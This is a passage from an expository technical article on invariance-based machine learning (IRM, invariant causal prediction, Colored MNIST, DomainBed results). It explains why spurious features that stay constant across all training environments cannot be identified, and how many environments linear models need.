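# Spurious features that stay invariant across every available environment

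## Environments, invariance and spurious features

Invariance-based machine-learning methods compare data from several sources and keep only the features whose relation to the right answer stays the same in all of them. This comparison often reveals a misleading feature, because the feature predicts well in one hospital, country or year and badly in another. But the comparison misses some misleading features because their relation to the right answer happens to be constant in every source the learner has. That relation changes only when someone uses the predictor somewhere new.

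The standard illustration is a classifier that sorts pictures of cows from pictures of camels, which *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) presents as a thought experiment. Most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, so a neural network can reach a low error by calling green landscapes cows and beige ones camels. It then fails on an easy picture of a cow on a sandy beach. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) gives a real example, in which a commercial image tagger did not include "cow" in its top five tags for a photograph of cows by the sea. The tags were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore", each with a confidence of at least 0.97.

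The *label*, written Y, is the answer the classifier should give, here cow or camel. The input, X, is the picture. A *feature* is anything a computer can calculate from the input, such as the colour of the background or the outline of the animal. A feature is *spurious* if it predicts the label in the available data but can fail to predict it elsewhere, and is not what the predictor's makers want it to rely on. Usage of the word varies. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) avoids it because recent work applies it to any feature that correlates with the label without causing it, even one that the label causes. In that case the correlation is genuine, though it may not hold elsewhere.

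### Environments and interventions

An *environment* is a source or condition of data collection with its own data distribution, such as a hospital, a year or a group of labellers. Researchers commonly discard the record of which environment each example came from. Arjovsky and colleagues give the example of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The original data came from different writers under different conditions, and the makers of MNIST shuffled them so that the training and test sets would contain similar mixes. Shuffling also hides which regularities hold from one writer to the next. Suppose that 80% of the cow pictures from one country show pasture, and 90% of those from another do. That difference is a reason to distrust grass as a sign of a cow, but pooling the pictures hides it.

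The *available* environments are those from which the learner has data, and they form the set $\mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}$ (for "training"). The larger set $\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}$ contains every environment in which people may use the predictor. Arjovsky and colleagues define this set broadly and would include even an environment in which somebody has switched off the Sun. The *risk* of a predictor $f$ in environment $e$, written $R^e(f)$, is its average loss there. Arjovsky and colleagues would like to minimize the highest risk that $f$ has in any environment of $\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}$. Nobody can compute this maximum, because the learner has no data from most of those environments. A method has to work with $\mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}$ and add an assumption about how the other environments resemble the available ones.

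The usual assumption, taken from the theory of causation, is that each environment results from an intervention. A *structural causal model* is a list of equations, each of which computes one variable from its direct causes and random noise. An *intervention* changes one variable from outside, replacing its equation and leaving the others as they were. A *causal feature* is a direct cause of the label. Kaddour and colleagues explain the difference between intervening and observing with a lawn sprinkler. A farmer who notices that the sprinkler ran for ten minutes has a clue to the season, and so to the rain and to how slippery the pavement is. If the farmer sets the sprinkler to ten minutes, the setting gives no information about the season. In the earlier example, the cows by the sea come from an intervention on the background. The assumption depends on the causal model being right, for instance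 in having no hidden common causes, and this is hard to verify.

Arjovsky and colleagues give a numerical example. A variable $X_1$ with variance $\sigma^2$ is a cause of the label $Y$, which equals $X_1$ plus noise that also has variance $\sigma^2$. A second variable, $X_2$, is an effect of the label and equals $Y$ plus noise of variance 1. The two available environments have $\sigma^2 = 10$ and $\sigma^2 = 20$.

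- The best linear prediction of $Y$ from $X_1$ alone gives it a weight of 1 in both environments.
- The best prediction from $X_2$ alone gives it a weight of $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2 + \tfrac{1}{2})$, which is 0.952 in the first environment and 0.976 in the second.
- The best prediction from both variables puts about 0.91 on $X_2$ in the first environment and 0.95 in the second, and nearly all the remaining weight on $X_1$.

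Ordinary training therefore relies almost entirely on the effect, $X_2$, because it predicts more accurately than $X_1$ within the available data. An intervention that fixes $X_2$ at a million makes the resulting predictor useless but doesn't affect a predictor that uses only $X_1$.

### The invariance condition

A feature $\Phi(X)$ is *invariant* across a set of environments if

$$P_e(Y \mid \Phi(X) = h) = P_{e'}(Y \mid \Phi(X) = h)$$

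for every pair of environments $e$ and $e'$ in the set and every value $h$ that occurs in both. Here $P_e$ is the probability distribution in environment $e$. Given the value of the feature, then, the name of the environment adds no information about the label. The feature itself may be common in one environment and rare in another.

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned this condition into a method for finding causes, now known as invariant causal prediction. The direct causes of the label, taken together, satisfy the condition in every environment that arises from interventions on variables other than the label. A set that leaves out a direct cause may fail it, even if the set includes an indirect cause instead. The method tests, for each subset of the measured variables, whether the distribution of the label given those variables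 differs between environments. It then reports the variables shared by all the subsets that the test does not reject. With high probability, every variable it reports is a cause.

One example comes from gene-knockout experiments. The activity of the gene YMR321C varied more in the knockout data than in the observational data, so the empty set of predictors failed the test. Given the activity of a second gene, YPL273W, the difference between the two kinds of data was no longer significant, and the set containing that gene passed.

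A set of variables can pass the invariance test without being the set of causes, and Peters and colleagues point out that several different sets can pass on the same data. If all the environments are identical, comparing them rules out nothing. Their method reports only the variables that every passing set shares, so it reports fewer as more sets pass, and may report none. This caution suits a scientist who wants to avoid false discoveries, but it is little help to an engineer who needs a working predictor.

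### Invariant risk minimization

Invariant causal prediction also needs a list of meaningful variables to choose from, and the number of subsets doubles with each variable added. A photograph supplies hundreds of thousands of pixels, none of which is a plausible cause of anything. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore had a network learn the feature instead of picking it from a list. Their principle, invariant risk minimization, is the following constrained problem:

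$$\min_{\Phi,\, w} \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar{w}} R^e(\bar{w} \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for every } e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}.$$

The function $\Phi$ turns the input into a feature, and the classifier $w$ turns the feature into a prediction, so $w \circ \Phi$ is the whole predictor. The sum is the total risk over the available environments, which ordinary training (*empirical risk minimization*, or ERM) also minimizes. The constraint, which ERM lacks, requires the same $w$ to be the best possible classifier on top of $\Phi$ in each environment separately, where $\bar{w}$ runs over all the alternatives. Without the sum, a useless feature that is the same for every picture could satisfy the constraint.

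Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) prove in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that, for the usual loss functions, the constraint holds exactly when the average of $Y$ given the feature is the same in every environment. This is slightly weaker than requiring the whole distribution of $Y$ given the feature to be the same. In the numerical case above, $X_1$ satisfies only the weaker requirement, because the noise in $Y$ is larger in one environment than in the other. When the label has only two values, the average determines the whole distribution, so the two requirements are equivalent.

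The constraint is hard to handle, because checking it means solving a second minimization inside the first. Arjovsky and colleagues replaced it with a penalty:

$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}} \Big( R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \, \big\| \nabla_{w \mid w = 1.0}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \big\|^2 \Big).$$

Now $\Phi$ is the entire predictor and outputs a score. The classifier $w$ is a single number, fixed at 1, that multiplies the score. The gradient $\nabla_{w \mid w=1.0}$ measures how fast the risk in environment $e$ would change if all the scores were scaled slightly up or down. If it is zero in every environment, a small rescaling in any one environment would not reduce the risk there. The experimenter chooses $\lambda$, which sets the weight of the penalty relative to accuracy.

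### The Colored MNIST experiment

To test the practical form, Arjovsky and colleagues built a task with a known spurious feature. They gave each MNIST image a preliminary label, 0 for digits 0 to 4 and 1 for digits 5 to 9, then flipped this label at random in 25% of cases to get the final label. The digit's shape therefore agrees with the final label 75% of the time in every environment, so a predictor that uses shape alone cannot exceed 75% accuracy.

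Next they coloured each image red or green according to its final label, with some exceptions. The colour disagreed with the label in 20% of cases in the first training environment and 10% in the second, so colour predicted the label better than shape did during training. In the test environment, the colour disagreed with the label in 90% of cases.

| Model | Accuracy in training environments (%) | Accuracy in test environment (%) |
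|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4 | 17.1 |
| Invariant risk minimization | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| Ordinary training on greyscale images | 73.5 | 73.0 |
| Best possible invariant predictor | 75 | 75 |

The greyscale model cannot use colour, and invariant risk minimization came within about six points of its accuracy without being told which feature to ignore. The penalty works here because a red image has label 1 with a probability of about 0.8 in the first training environment and 0.9 in the second, so no single level of confidence in colour is best for both. Shape predicts the label with a probability of 0.75 in each. If the colours had disagreed with the labels equally often in the two training environments, there would have been no difference for the penalty to act on.

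### What later benchmarks found

These figures date from 2019, and the advantage has not carried over to broader tests. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) introduced DomainBed, a common test bed for such methods built by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who had both worked on invariant risk minimization. They compared nine algorithms on seven image datasets, with three ways of tuning the settings, and trained 45,900 networks in all. No method beat the average accuracy of well-tuned ordinary training by more than one point. When they tuned on held-back data from the training environments, ordinary training averaged 67.0% and invariant risk minimization 66.0%.

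Even on Colored MNIST, the result depended on the data used for tuning. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz held out each of the three environments in turn and averaged the scores. With settings tuned on the training environments, invariant risk minimization scored 51.8% and ordinary training 52.0%. Invariant risk minimization did better, by 70.2% to 58.5%, when they tuned on data from the test environment, but they do not accept this as a valid benchmark because real users have no such data. The difference probably arises because using colour improves a predictor's accuracy on validation data from the two original training environments, so a search for the highest validation accuracy will tend to favour settings that leave the penalty weak. The worst case is also much lower than the averages. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that ordinary training scored 10.0% in the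 environment with reversed colours, the same as a predictor using colour alone would score.

Other comparisons mostly agree. *EMGBench* (2024), a benchmark on electrical signals from muscles, found that invariant risk minimization performed about as well as standard training. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) attributes the gains reported before DomainBed largely to inconsistent evaluation. However, *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) estimates that invariant risk minimization lowers the worst-case risk on a version of Colored MNIST from about 0.95 with standard training to about 0.65, which is a real improvement but still too high for the predictor to be safe.

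These results partly reflect the datasets and the penalty used, so they are not clear evidence against the invariance condition itself. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that in the DomainBed datasets other than Colored MNIST, a change of environment alters how the images look but probably not how they map to labels. An invariance penalty therefore has little to remove in these datasets. The penalty is also a relaxed version of the original constraint and checks much less. Kamath and colleagues reduced Colored MNIST to two bits, one for shape and one for colour, and found a case in which the relaxed constraint does harm. Shape disagreed with the label 10% of the time, and colour 20% and 25% of the time in the two training environments. When they reversed the colours, the original constraint gave a loss of 0.18, ordinary training 0.28 and the relaxed constraint 0.38. A predictor that still used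 colour had satisfied the relaxed constraint in both training environments.

Better optimization would fix that fault, but it cannot make up for having too few environments, as Rosenfeld and colleagues show, or environments that are too alike. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* that without variation between environments, the invariant features can be impossible to identify even from unlimited data.

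### Activations, probes and personas

The same vocabulary applies to language models, which are neural networks that learn to predict the next piece of a text. As a model processes a sentence, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers called *activations*. A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train on these activations without changing the model. A typical probe takes the activations for a statement such as "Paris is in France" as its input X and predicts the label Y, true or false. An environment might be a subject area or the group of people who supplied the labels.

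A *persona* is a character or type of author that the model imitates when it writes, such as a careful physician or a believer in astrology. A model trained on text by many kinds of people learns many personas, and it can answer the same question differently depending on which one it imitates in response to the preceding text. Its activations may therefore carry information about whether the current persona would assert a statement as well as about whether the statement is true.

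## Why an invariance test accepts a correlate that never varies

Invariant risk minimization could detect colour as a misleading feature in Colored MNIST because colour predicted the label better in one training environment than in the other. A small change to the numbers removes this difference. Suppose that each image has two features, shape and colour, and that both features and the label $Y$ take the value 0 or 1. The two labels are equally likely. In both available environments, shape agrees with the label 75% of the time and colour agrees with it 90% of the time. Among images with the same label, shape and colour are independent.

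The two environments can differ in other ways. Each image might also have a mark in the corner that agrees with the label 95% of the time in one environment and 60% in the other. An invariance test would reject the mark and accept colour. An engineer who sees the test reject one misleading feature therefore can't assume it has rejected them all.

### The example in numbers

Write $C$ for colour, with $C = 1$ for red. Bayes' rule gives

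$$P_e(Y = 1 \mid C = 1) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1} = 0.9$$

in both environments. The same calculation for shape gives 0.75 in both, so both features pass.

A learner that has both features can combine them by adding their log-odds. The log-odds of an answer is the natural logarithm of the ratio of its probability to that of the opposite answer. Colour contributes $\ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20$ towards the answer it favours, and shape contributes $\ln(0.75/0.25) = 1.10$. Since 2.20 is larger than 1.10, the best joint rule always gives colour's answer. Shape affects only the confidence, which is 96% when the two features agree and 75% when they disagree. The rule is right 90% of the time, and the pair of features also passes the test, because neither contribution changes between environments.

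Now suppose somebody uses this predictor on images where the colours are reversed, so that colour agrees with the label only 10% of the time. Its accuracy falls from 90% to 10%, while a predictor based on shape alone would still be right 75% of the time. In 22.5% of the new images, both features point to the wrong answer, and the predictor gives that answer a probability of 96%.

A modest difference between the training environments would have prevented this. Suppose colour agrees with the label 90% of the time in one environment and 80% in the other, as in Colored MNIST. With 1,000 red images from each environment, this gap is about six times its standard error, so the test rejects colour. It also rejects shape and colour together, because when they disagree, colour is right 75% of the time in one environment and 57% in the other. This leaves shape as the only useful feature. Kamath and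 colleagues prove a more general result for two-valued features like these. If the environments cover every rate of agreement between colour and label from 0 to 1, the only invariant predictors are one that depends only on shape and one that gives the same output for every image.

The test therefore responds to a change in how well colour predicts the label. How well it predicts, and why, make no difference.

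### Two causal chains with the same data

A better test on the same data would not help, because two different causal processes can produce exactly these data. In the shape-first chain (shape → label → colour), an annotator reads the digit and mislabels it 25% of the time, then someone picks an ink colour to match the label and gets it wrong 10% of the time. In the colour-first chain (colour → label → shape), an annotator labels the ink colour and gets it wrong 10% of the time, then a writer draws a digit to match the label and gets it wrong 25% of the time.

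Either chain gives the following probabilities.

| Features that match the label | Probability |
|---|---|
| Shape and colour | 0.675 |
| Colour only | 0.225 |
| Shape only | 0.075 |
| Neither | 0.025 |

The chains differ once somebody intervenes on colour. Suppose a coin toss decides the colour of every image. In the shape-first chain, the annotator has already chosen the label from the digit, so the new colour is unrelated to the label. In the colour-first chain, the annotator chooses the label from the new colour, so colour predicts the label as well as before.

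| Predictor | Accuracy after random colouring, shape-first chain (%) | Accuracy after random colouring, colour-first chain (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Follows shape | 75 | 75 |
| Follows colour | 50 | 90 |

Both chains generate the same data with the same probabilities, so a learning procedure must treat them alike. If it chooses colour, it is wrong about the shape-first chain, and if it chooses shape, it is wrong about the colour-first chain and loses 15 points of accuracy there. A procedure that chooses at random will sometimes be wrong about each. More data would only make the estimates of the four probabilities in the first table more exact, and these are the same for both chains.

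Rosenfeld and colleagues make a similar point about their own model, in which the label generates the features. They note that the same data could equally come from features that generate the label, and call the two directions "a priori indistinguishable". Additional assumptions can sometimes reveal the direction, and Peters and colleagues list several that their method doesn't use, such as non-Gaussian noise and nonlinear equations. These don't help with the coloured digits, because each arrow in both chains is the same kind of mechanism, a copy with occasional errors.

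Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) tested the argument on images in *ZIN*. They considered a learner whose data comes from several environments, with no record of which example came from which. In their mixture, shape agrees with the label 75% of the time and colour 85%. These figures fit a process in which shape causes the label and colour agrees with it 80% of the time in one hidden environment and 90% in the other. They fit equally well if colour causes the label and shape agrees with it 80% of the time in one environment and 70% in the other. The ordinary Colored MNIST follows the first process, and Lin and colleagues built a companion dataset, MCOLOR, that follows the second. In each test set, the non-causal feature agreed with the label only 10% of the time.

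| Method | Has environment labels | Colored MNIST, test accuracy (%) | MCOLOR, test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 14.5 | 80.1 |
| Learning from failures | No | 21.2 | 74.2 |
| Environment inference | No | 67.2 | 17.8 |
| Invariant risk minimization | Yes | 66.4 | 84.7 |

Learning from failures gives extra weight to examples that a simple network gets wrong. Environment inference uses an ordinarily trained model to split the mixture into artificial environments, and assumes that this model relies on the misleading feature. That assumption holds for Colored MNIST, where the method does about as well as invariant risk minimization does with the true environments. On MCOLOR, it leads the method to treat shape as the invariant feature, and accuracy falls to 17.8%. None of the three methods without environment labels does well on both datasets. Lin and colleagues prove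 more generally that for any such mixture, another process with different invariant features generates the same distribution.

Invariant risk minimization succeeds on both datasets because it has environment labels that mark a real difference. In the tied example, shape, colour and label have the same joint distribution in every environment, so the environment labels are unrelated to all three and are no more useful than labels assigned at random. The learner is in the same position as one with mixed data.

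### No variation, no identification

Zhou and colleagues state this as a corollary for continuous features. In their model the label is a weighted sum of the invariant features plus Gaussian noise. The spurious features depend on the label through

$$X_{\text{sp}}^{(e)} = \mu^{(e)}\, Y + \eta,$$

where $\eta$ is noise and $\mu^{(e)}$ sets how strongly the label affects each spurious feature in environment $e$. If $\mu^{(e)}$ is the same in every available environment, the invariant features are unidentifiable regardless of sample size. The proof takes one line. Nothing else in the model depends on the environment, so the features and the label have the same joint distribution everywhere, and every candidate set of features passes the invariance condition. "Unidentifiable" here means that the invariance condition does not single out the right features. The corollary covers the case of no variation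 at all; how much variation is enough, and in how many directions, is a further question about the environments.

Their experiments with coloured digits fit the corollary only roughly. When colour was equally reliable in all training environments, invariant risk minimization was 61% accurate on the group of images where it did worst, against 54% for ordinary training. When the environments were very different, the figures were 84% and 76%. Variation helped a great deal, as the theory predicts. But the seven-point advantage without variation cannot come from comparing environments, and is probably a side effect of how the penalty changes training.

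### Ties in stability and exact ties

In the main example, shape and colour both pass the invariance test in every available environment, so the test cannot distinguish between them. The two features disagree on 30% of the images, and a person who knows what the predictor is for could look at those images and see which feature it should follow.

In the existing data, colour matches the label in three quarters of the images where colour and shape disagree. Collecting more labels from the same sources would therefore strengthen the statistical case for colour, even if the makers want the predictor to use shape.

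In an exact tie, the two features have the same value on every observed example. This would happen if every image with shape 1 were red and every image with shape 0 were green, or if every photographed cow stood on grass and every camel on sand. A predictor that uses the animal and one that uses the background then give the same answers with the same confidence on all the data. No measure of accuracy or calibration on those data can distinguish the two predictors or show which feature a trained network uses.

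The invariance condition does not constrain the missing cases either. Patel (2026) points out in *What Environment Invariance Identifies* that comparing environments is meaningful only for feature values that occur in all of them. If no environment contains a cow on sand, the data do not determine the network's answer for such a picture, which depends instead on accidents of the network's design and training.

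An exact tie can also arise by chance in a small sample. If two features disagree in one image out of a thousand, a collection of 500 images has about a 61% chance of containing no disagreement. A larger collection from the same environments would probably contain some, which would end the exact tie but leave the features tied in stability.

### Abstaining and committing

Methods built on the same invariance condition handle a tie in opposite ways. Invariant causal prediction returns only the features common to every set that passes its test. In the main example, four sets pass: shape alone, colour alone, both together, and the empty set. These sets have no feature in common, so the method returns none.

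The sets that the method tests include the set of true causes, and a test at the 5% level accepts that set with a probability of at least 95%. When it does, everything the method reports is a true cause. This guarantee holds no matter how uninformative the environments are, because an empty report contains no false causes.

Invariant risk minimization returns a single predictor. All the candidates satisfy its constraint, so the method picks the one with the lowest risk. With the usual logarithmic loss, the average loss is 0.56 for shape, 0.33 for colour and 0.28 for the pair. The method therefore picks the pair and relies on colour, as ordinary training would. This is worse than an arbitrary choice between tied features, because a spurious feature that passes the test often predicts better within the available data. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that with too few environments, some predictor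 that relies on environment-dependent features can satisfy the constraint and have a lower risk than the best predictor without them.

*Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (Gu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes the same contrast for linear models with unlimited data. Invariant causal prediction returns a subset of the true causes, which easily shrinks to the empty set when there are too few interventions. Least-squares fitting with a strict invariance penalty keeps all the true causes but may add other variables. Except in degenerate cases, this method removes a variable that the label directly causes if some environment intervenes on that variable.

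An empty report is not good evidence of a tie, however, because it has other explanations, such as a label distribution that never changes. Patel notes that a constant feature, which has the same value for every input, passes the invariance condition exactly when the label has the same distribution in every environment. The empty set then passes, so no feature can belong to every passing set. This happens in the coloured-digit example even when colour's relationship to the label varies and so shows colour to be spurious, because half of the labels are 1 in both environments.

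The following table shows the results of both methods on four versions of the example, assuming unlimited data. In the versions where the label distribution changes, shape 1 makes up 50% of the images in one environment and 70% in the other, which raises the share of images with label 1 from 50% to 60%.

| Colour agrees with label | Share of images with label 1 | Sets that pass | Invariant causal prediction reports | Invariant risk minimization uses |
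|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, 90% | 50%, 50% | Empty set, shape, colour, pair | Nothing | Pair |
| 90%, 80% | 50%, 50% | Empty set, shape | Nothing | Shape |
| 90%, 90% | 50%, 60% | Shape, pair | Shape | Pair |
| 90%, 80% | 50%, 60% | Shape | Shape | Shape |

In the third row, colour fails the test on its own because the probability that a red image has label 1 rises from 0.90 to 0.93. Shape and colour together still pass, because once the predictor has the shape, a change in how common each shape is makes no difference, and colour's link to the label is constant. Invariant causal prediction correctly selects shape, while invariant risk minimization still relies on colour and would fall to 10% accuracy in a balanced environment with reversed colours.

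Patel names the two kinds of variation in this table. *Parent activation* is variation that makes the test reject every set that leaves out a direct cause of the label. *Descendant activation* is variation that makes it reject every set that contains an effect of the label, direct or indirect. If the environments provide both, and none of them changes how the label itself arises, a set passes exactly when it contains all the direct causes and no effects. The third row has parent activation but not descendant activation.

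Mogensen, Thams and Peters (2022), in *Invariant Ancestry Search*, derive a formula for what invariant causal prediction returns when data are unlimited. The method returns a direct cause of the label if and only if the environment acts directly on that cause, or acts on another cause of the label that the first one influences. In the second row of the table, the environment acts only on colour, which is an effect of the label, so the method returns nothing. They describe such a result as correct but "non-informative".

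Small samples can also leave the report empty, because a weak test accepts too many sets. In simulations by Patel with 500 samples, the test accepted on average 25 of 210 candidate sets of four variables, although at most one could be the full set of causes, and the intersection of the accepted sets was empty. With 2,000 samples, the test accepted four sets. A scientist who gets an empty report has to find out whether the features are tied, the label distribution is constant, or there are too few data.

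### Harm from a constant correlate

If colour agrees with the label 90% of the time wherever people use the predictor, the predictor should follow colour. Restricting it to shape would lower its accuracy by 15 points with no benefit.

Requiring invariance can be unnecessarily cautious and rule out a useful feature, as Gu and colleagues illustrate with pictures of cows and camels. The background matches the animal in 95% of pictures in one environment and 70% in another, so an invariant predictor must ignore it. But the background would be a useful clue in any new environment where it matches more than half the time.

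For the coloured digits, the trade-off depends on how often people will use the predictor where the colours are reversed. If a fraction $q$ of all uses are of this kind, following colour gives an average accuracy of

$$0.9(1 - q) + 0.1q = 0.9 - 0.8q.$$

This is higher than the 75% from shape when $q$ is below 18.75%. Someone who cares only about average accuracy and is confident that reversals are rare should use colour.

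The objection fails if it relies on the available environments to show that colour will stay linked to the label in use. If that link broke in half of all environments, two chosen at random would still both show it intact a quarter of the time. Real training environments are rarely chosen at random. They often share equipment, instructions or staff, which can keep a correlation constant until the predictor is used elsewhere. The training data contain no reversed images, so they give no direct estimate of $q$. Average accuracy is also the wrong measure where a single failure is very harmful, or where all the failures would affect the same users. Invariant risk minimization is designed for the worst environment for this reason. In that environment, a predictor that follows colour scores 10%, while one that follows shape scores 75%.

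### Stable effects of the label

Another objection is to the word "spurious". In the shape-first chain, the label does determine the colour, which is why Rosenfeld and colleagues avoid the word. Doctors often diagnose a disease from its effects, and they are right to do so, as when they diagnose measles from its rash. A rule against using any effect of the label would exclude much of the evidence they rely on.

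Researchers also disagree about which features count as invariant. Lin and colleagues reserve the term for the direct causes of the label. In Rosenfeld and colleagues' model, the label generates all the features, and the invariant ones are those whose joint distribution with the label is the same in every environment. A stable effect of the label would be invariant under the second definition but not the first.

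The objection is correct that a feature is not spurious just because the label causes it. Arjovsky and colleagues call a correlation spurious when people do not expect it to hold in the future as it did in the past, which is a judgement about future use, not the direction of causation. By that standard, colour is harmless if its link to the label is the same in every environment where the predictor is used, but spurious if some environment breaks the link and the makers want the predictor to recognise digits.

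A measles predictor might be trained on records from several hospitals that all move measles patients to an isolation ward. Measles leads to both the rash and the move to the ward, and both may pass an invariance test on these records. In a hospital without an isolation policy, the rash would still help predict measles, but the ward would not. A doctor knows this from experience with hospitals and measles, but a learner has only the records, which include no hospital without the policy.

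## Checking what the available environments can tell apart

When two features are both invariant across the available environments, adding a new environment can distinguish them. For the coloured digits, an environment where colour predicts the label less reliably would do this. The main argument for invariance-based methods is that, with the right variation across environments, the intended features are *identifiable*, meaning that the data distributions determine them uniquely. The learner then needs neither a causal diagram nor a list of suspected spurious features.

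Two environments can be enough to identify the predictors that are invariant across a whole family. Kamath and colleagues prove that when only the reliability of colour changes, any two environments with different reliabilities have exactly the same invariant predictors as the whole infinite family. Similar results hold for other families in which the probabilities are *analytic* functions of a few adjustable quantities, meaning that their values on a small stretch determine them everywhere. If the inputs and labels have finitely many values, almost any two environments from such a family are enough. Continuity alone does not guarantee this. Kamath and colleagues construct a continuous family, with one quantity running from 0 to 1, in which a learner could see every environment up to ¼ and still not know which predictors are invariant in the rest.

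The variation must also leave the mechanism that produces the label unchanged. Within that limit, Peters and colleagues allow many kinds of intervention, including setting a variable to a fixed or random value, disturbing it, or changing how the variables other than the label cause one another. The experimenter need not know which variables were intervened on, and the guarantee against false causes still holds if examples are grouped into the wrong environments. But a hospital whose doctors diagnose a disease by a different standard violates the condition, so even the true causes may fail the test there.

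These conditions ensure that the right set of features passes, but the wrong sets fail only if the interventions affect the right variables. Gu and colleagues state this requirement for linear regression. If a set of variables includes a misleading one, regressing the label on that set separately in each environment must give coefficients that differ between at least two environments.

A feature can change a good deal without meeting this requirement, as one of their examples shows. The label has variance 1, and a cause accounts for half of it. An effect of the label equals 0.5 times the label plus noise of variance 1 in one environment, and 2 times the label plus the same noise in the other. The best linear prediction of the label from this effect multiplies it by

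$$\frac{0.5}{0.5^2+1} = \frac{2}{2^2+1} = 0.4$$

in both. Invariant risk minimization with squared loss compares only average labels, so it accepts the effect as readily as the cause. Even the average squared error is the same for both, at 0.5. A test of the whole distribution would reject the effect, because its prediction errors have a variance of 0.8 in one environment and 0.2 in the other.

### How many environments a linear model needs

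Checking every set of variables is rarely practical, so theorists have looked for a number of environments that always suffices. Rosenfeld and colleagues study a model with a label of +1 or −1. In every environment, the intended features scatter in the same way around one point when the label is +1 and around the opposite point when it is −1. The $d_s$ spurious features follow the same pattern, but their centres and noise levels depend on the environment. The learner sees a linear mixture of all the features and has unlimited data from each environment. Under mild conditions, invariant risk minimization then finds the best predictor based on the intended features if and only if there are more than $d_s$ environments.

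Two environments can be too few to rule out two spurious features. Suppose each feature has independent noise of variance 1, and the labels +1 and −1 are equally common. For the label +1, the features centre on (1, 3) in one environment and (3, 1) in the other, and for −1 the signs are reversed. Each feature alone fails the invariance test. For example, the log-odds of the label are 2 times the first feature in one environment and 6 times in the other. But for the label +1, the sum of the features centres on 4 in both environments, with noise of variance 2, so the log-odds are 4 times the sum in both. The sum passes the test and predicts the label correctly 99.8% of the time. If the centres move to (−1, −3) for +1 and (1, 3) for −1 in deployment, the same predictor is wrong 99.8% of the time.

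A third environment centred on (2, 1) would expose the sum, which would then centre on 3. More generally, when the noise levels are equal, a combination with weights $p$ stays the same across $E$ environments if

$$p \cdot (\mu_e - \mu_1) = 0 \quad \text{for } e = 2, \dots, E,$$

where $\mu_e$ is the centre of the spurious features in environment $e$. These are $E - 1$ equations in $d_s$ unknowns. A non-zero solution always exists when $E - 1$ is smaller than $d_s$, and in general none exists once there are $d_s + 1$ environments.

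Photographs with a thousand spurious features would thus require 1,001 environments. The later papers *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (Wang, Balasubramaniam and colleagues, 2023) and *Iterative Feature Matching* (Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2021) lower this number by assuming more about how the features vary.

| Method | Environments needed | What must vary |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant risk minimization | $d_s + 1$ | Centres of the spurious features, in every direction |
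| Subspace recovery from averages | $d_s + 1$ | The same |
| Subspace recovery with $k$ classes | $\lceil d_s/k \rceil + 1$ | Centres, with each class adding new directions |
| Subspace recovery from covariances | 2 | One noise level shared by all spurious features |
| Iterative feature matching | Order of $\log d_s$ | Covariances, at random in every direction and every environment |

Subspace recovery starts from the average input among positive examples in each environment. The intended features contribute equally to all these averages, so any difference between the averages lies along the spurious features. The method finds the directions in which the averages differ, removes them and trains an ordinary classifier on the rest. With several classes, each class has its own averages, so the method can need fewer environments. For 100 spurious features, ten classes can reduce the number needed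 from 101 to 11, provided that the classes' backgrounds don't all change together.

The covariance version compares how widely the positive examples scatter in two environments. Subtracting one covariance matrix from the other cancels the intended features and leaves the spurious ones. This works with two environments because Wang and colleagues assume that all spurious features share one noise level, which differs between the two. A spurious feature that scattered equally in both would look like an intended one. All the versions also require each intended feature to have the same distribution in every environment among examples with the same label. If the intended feature's distribution differed between hospitals in this way, the method could delete it.

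Iterative feature matching works in rounds, each using a different group of environments. Each round keeps the largest set of directions in which examples with the same label have the same spread in every environment in the group. With high probability, each round at least halves the number of spurious directions, so removing a thousand takes about ten rounds. The groups must not overlap because a spurious direction that happens to match in one group is unlikely to match in another.

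The low count depends on assuming that every environment adds independent random variation to the scatter of the spurious features in all directions. Chen and colleagues prove that, under this assumption, invariant risk minimization can still accept a purely spurious feature when there are $d_s$ or fewer environments. They also tested their own method on simulated data with 3 intended features, 32 spurious ones and between 3 and 15 environments, and it had the highest test accuracy for a given number of environments. They describe their assumptions as "fairly special". The randomness assumption is the important one here because it rules out any spurious feature that stays constant across environments.

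No such count is known for non-linear mixtures, and Rosenfeld and colleagues give a reason for pessimism. They construct a predictor that uses only the intended features on inputs close to the training environments, and all the features on other inputs. With 400 spurious features, it can match the ideal predictor on all but about one training example in $10^{21}$. In a sufficiently distant environment, it behaves like an ordinary predictor and can be wrong on nearly all examples if the correlations reverse. To prevent this, the training environments would have to nearly cover the environments of use, and in that case ordinary training should do well too. Wang and colleagues work around this in practice by applying their linear method to features extracted by a trained network. This raised worst-case accuracy on several real datasets, but the method's guarantee no longer applies.

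### The directions in which environments differ

Counting treats all environments as equally informative, although a second hospital with the same habits as the first adds nothing. Zhou and colleagues measure the differences themselves. In their model, described in the previous section, the vector $\mu^{(e)}$ lists how strongly the label affects each spurious feature in environment $e$. They combine these vectors into a matrix:

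$$\mathcal{F} = \sum_{e < e'} \big(\mu^{(e)} - \mu^{(e')}\big)\big(\mu^{(e)} - \mu^{(e')}\big)^{\top}.$$

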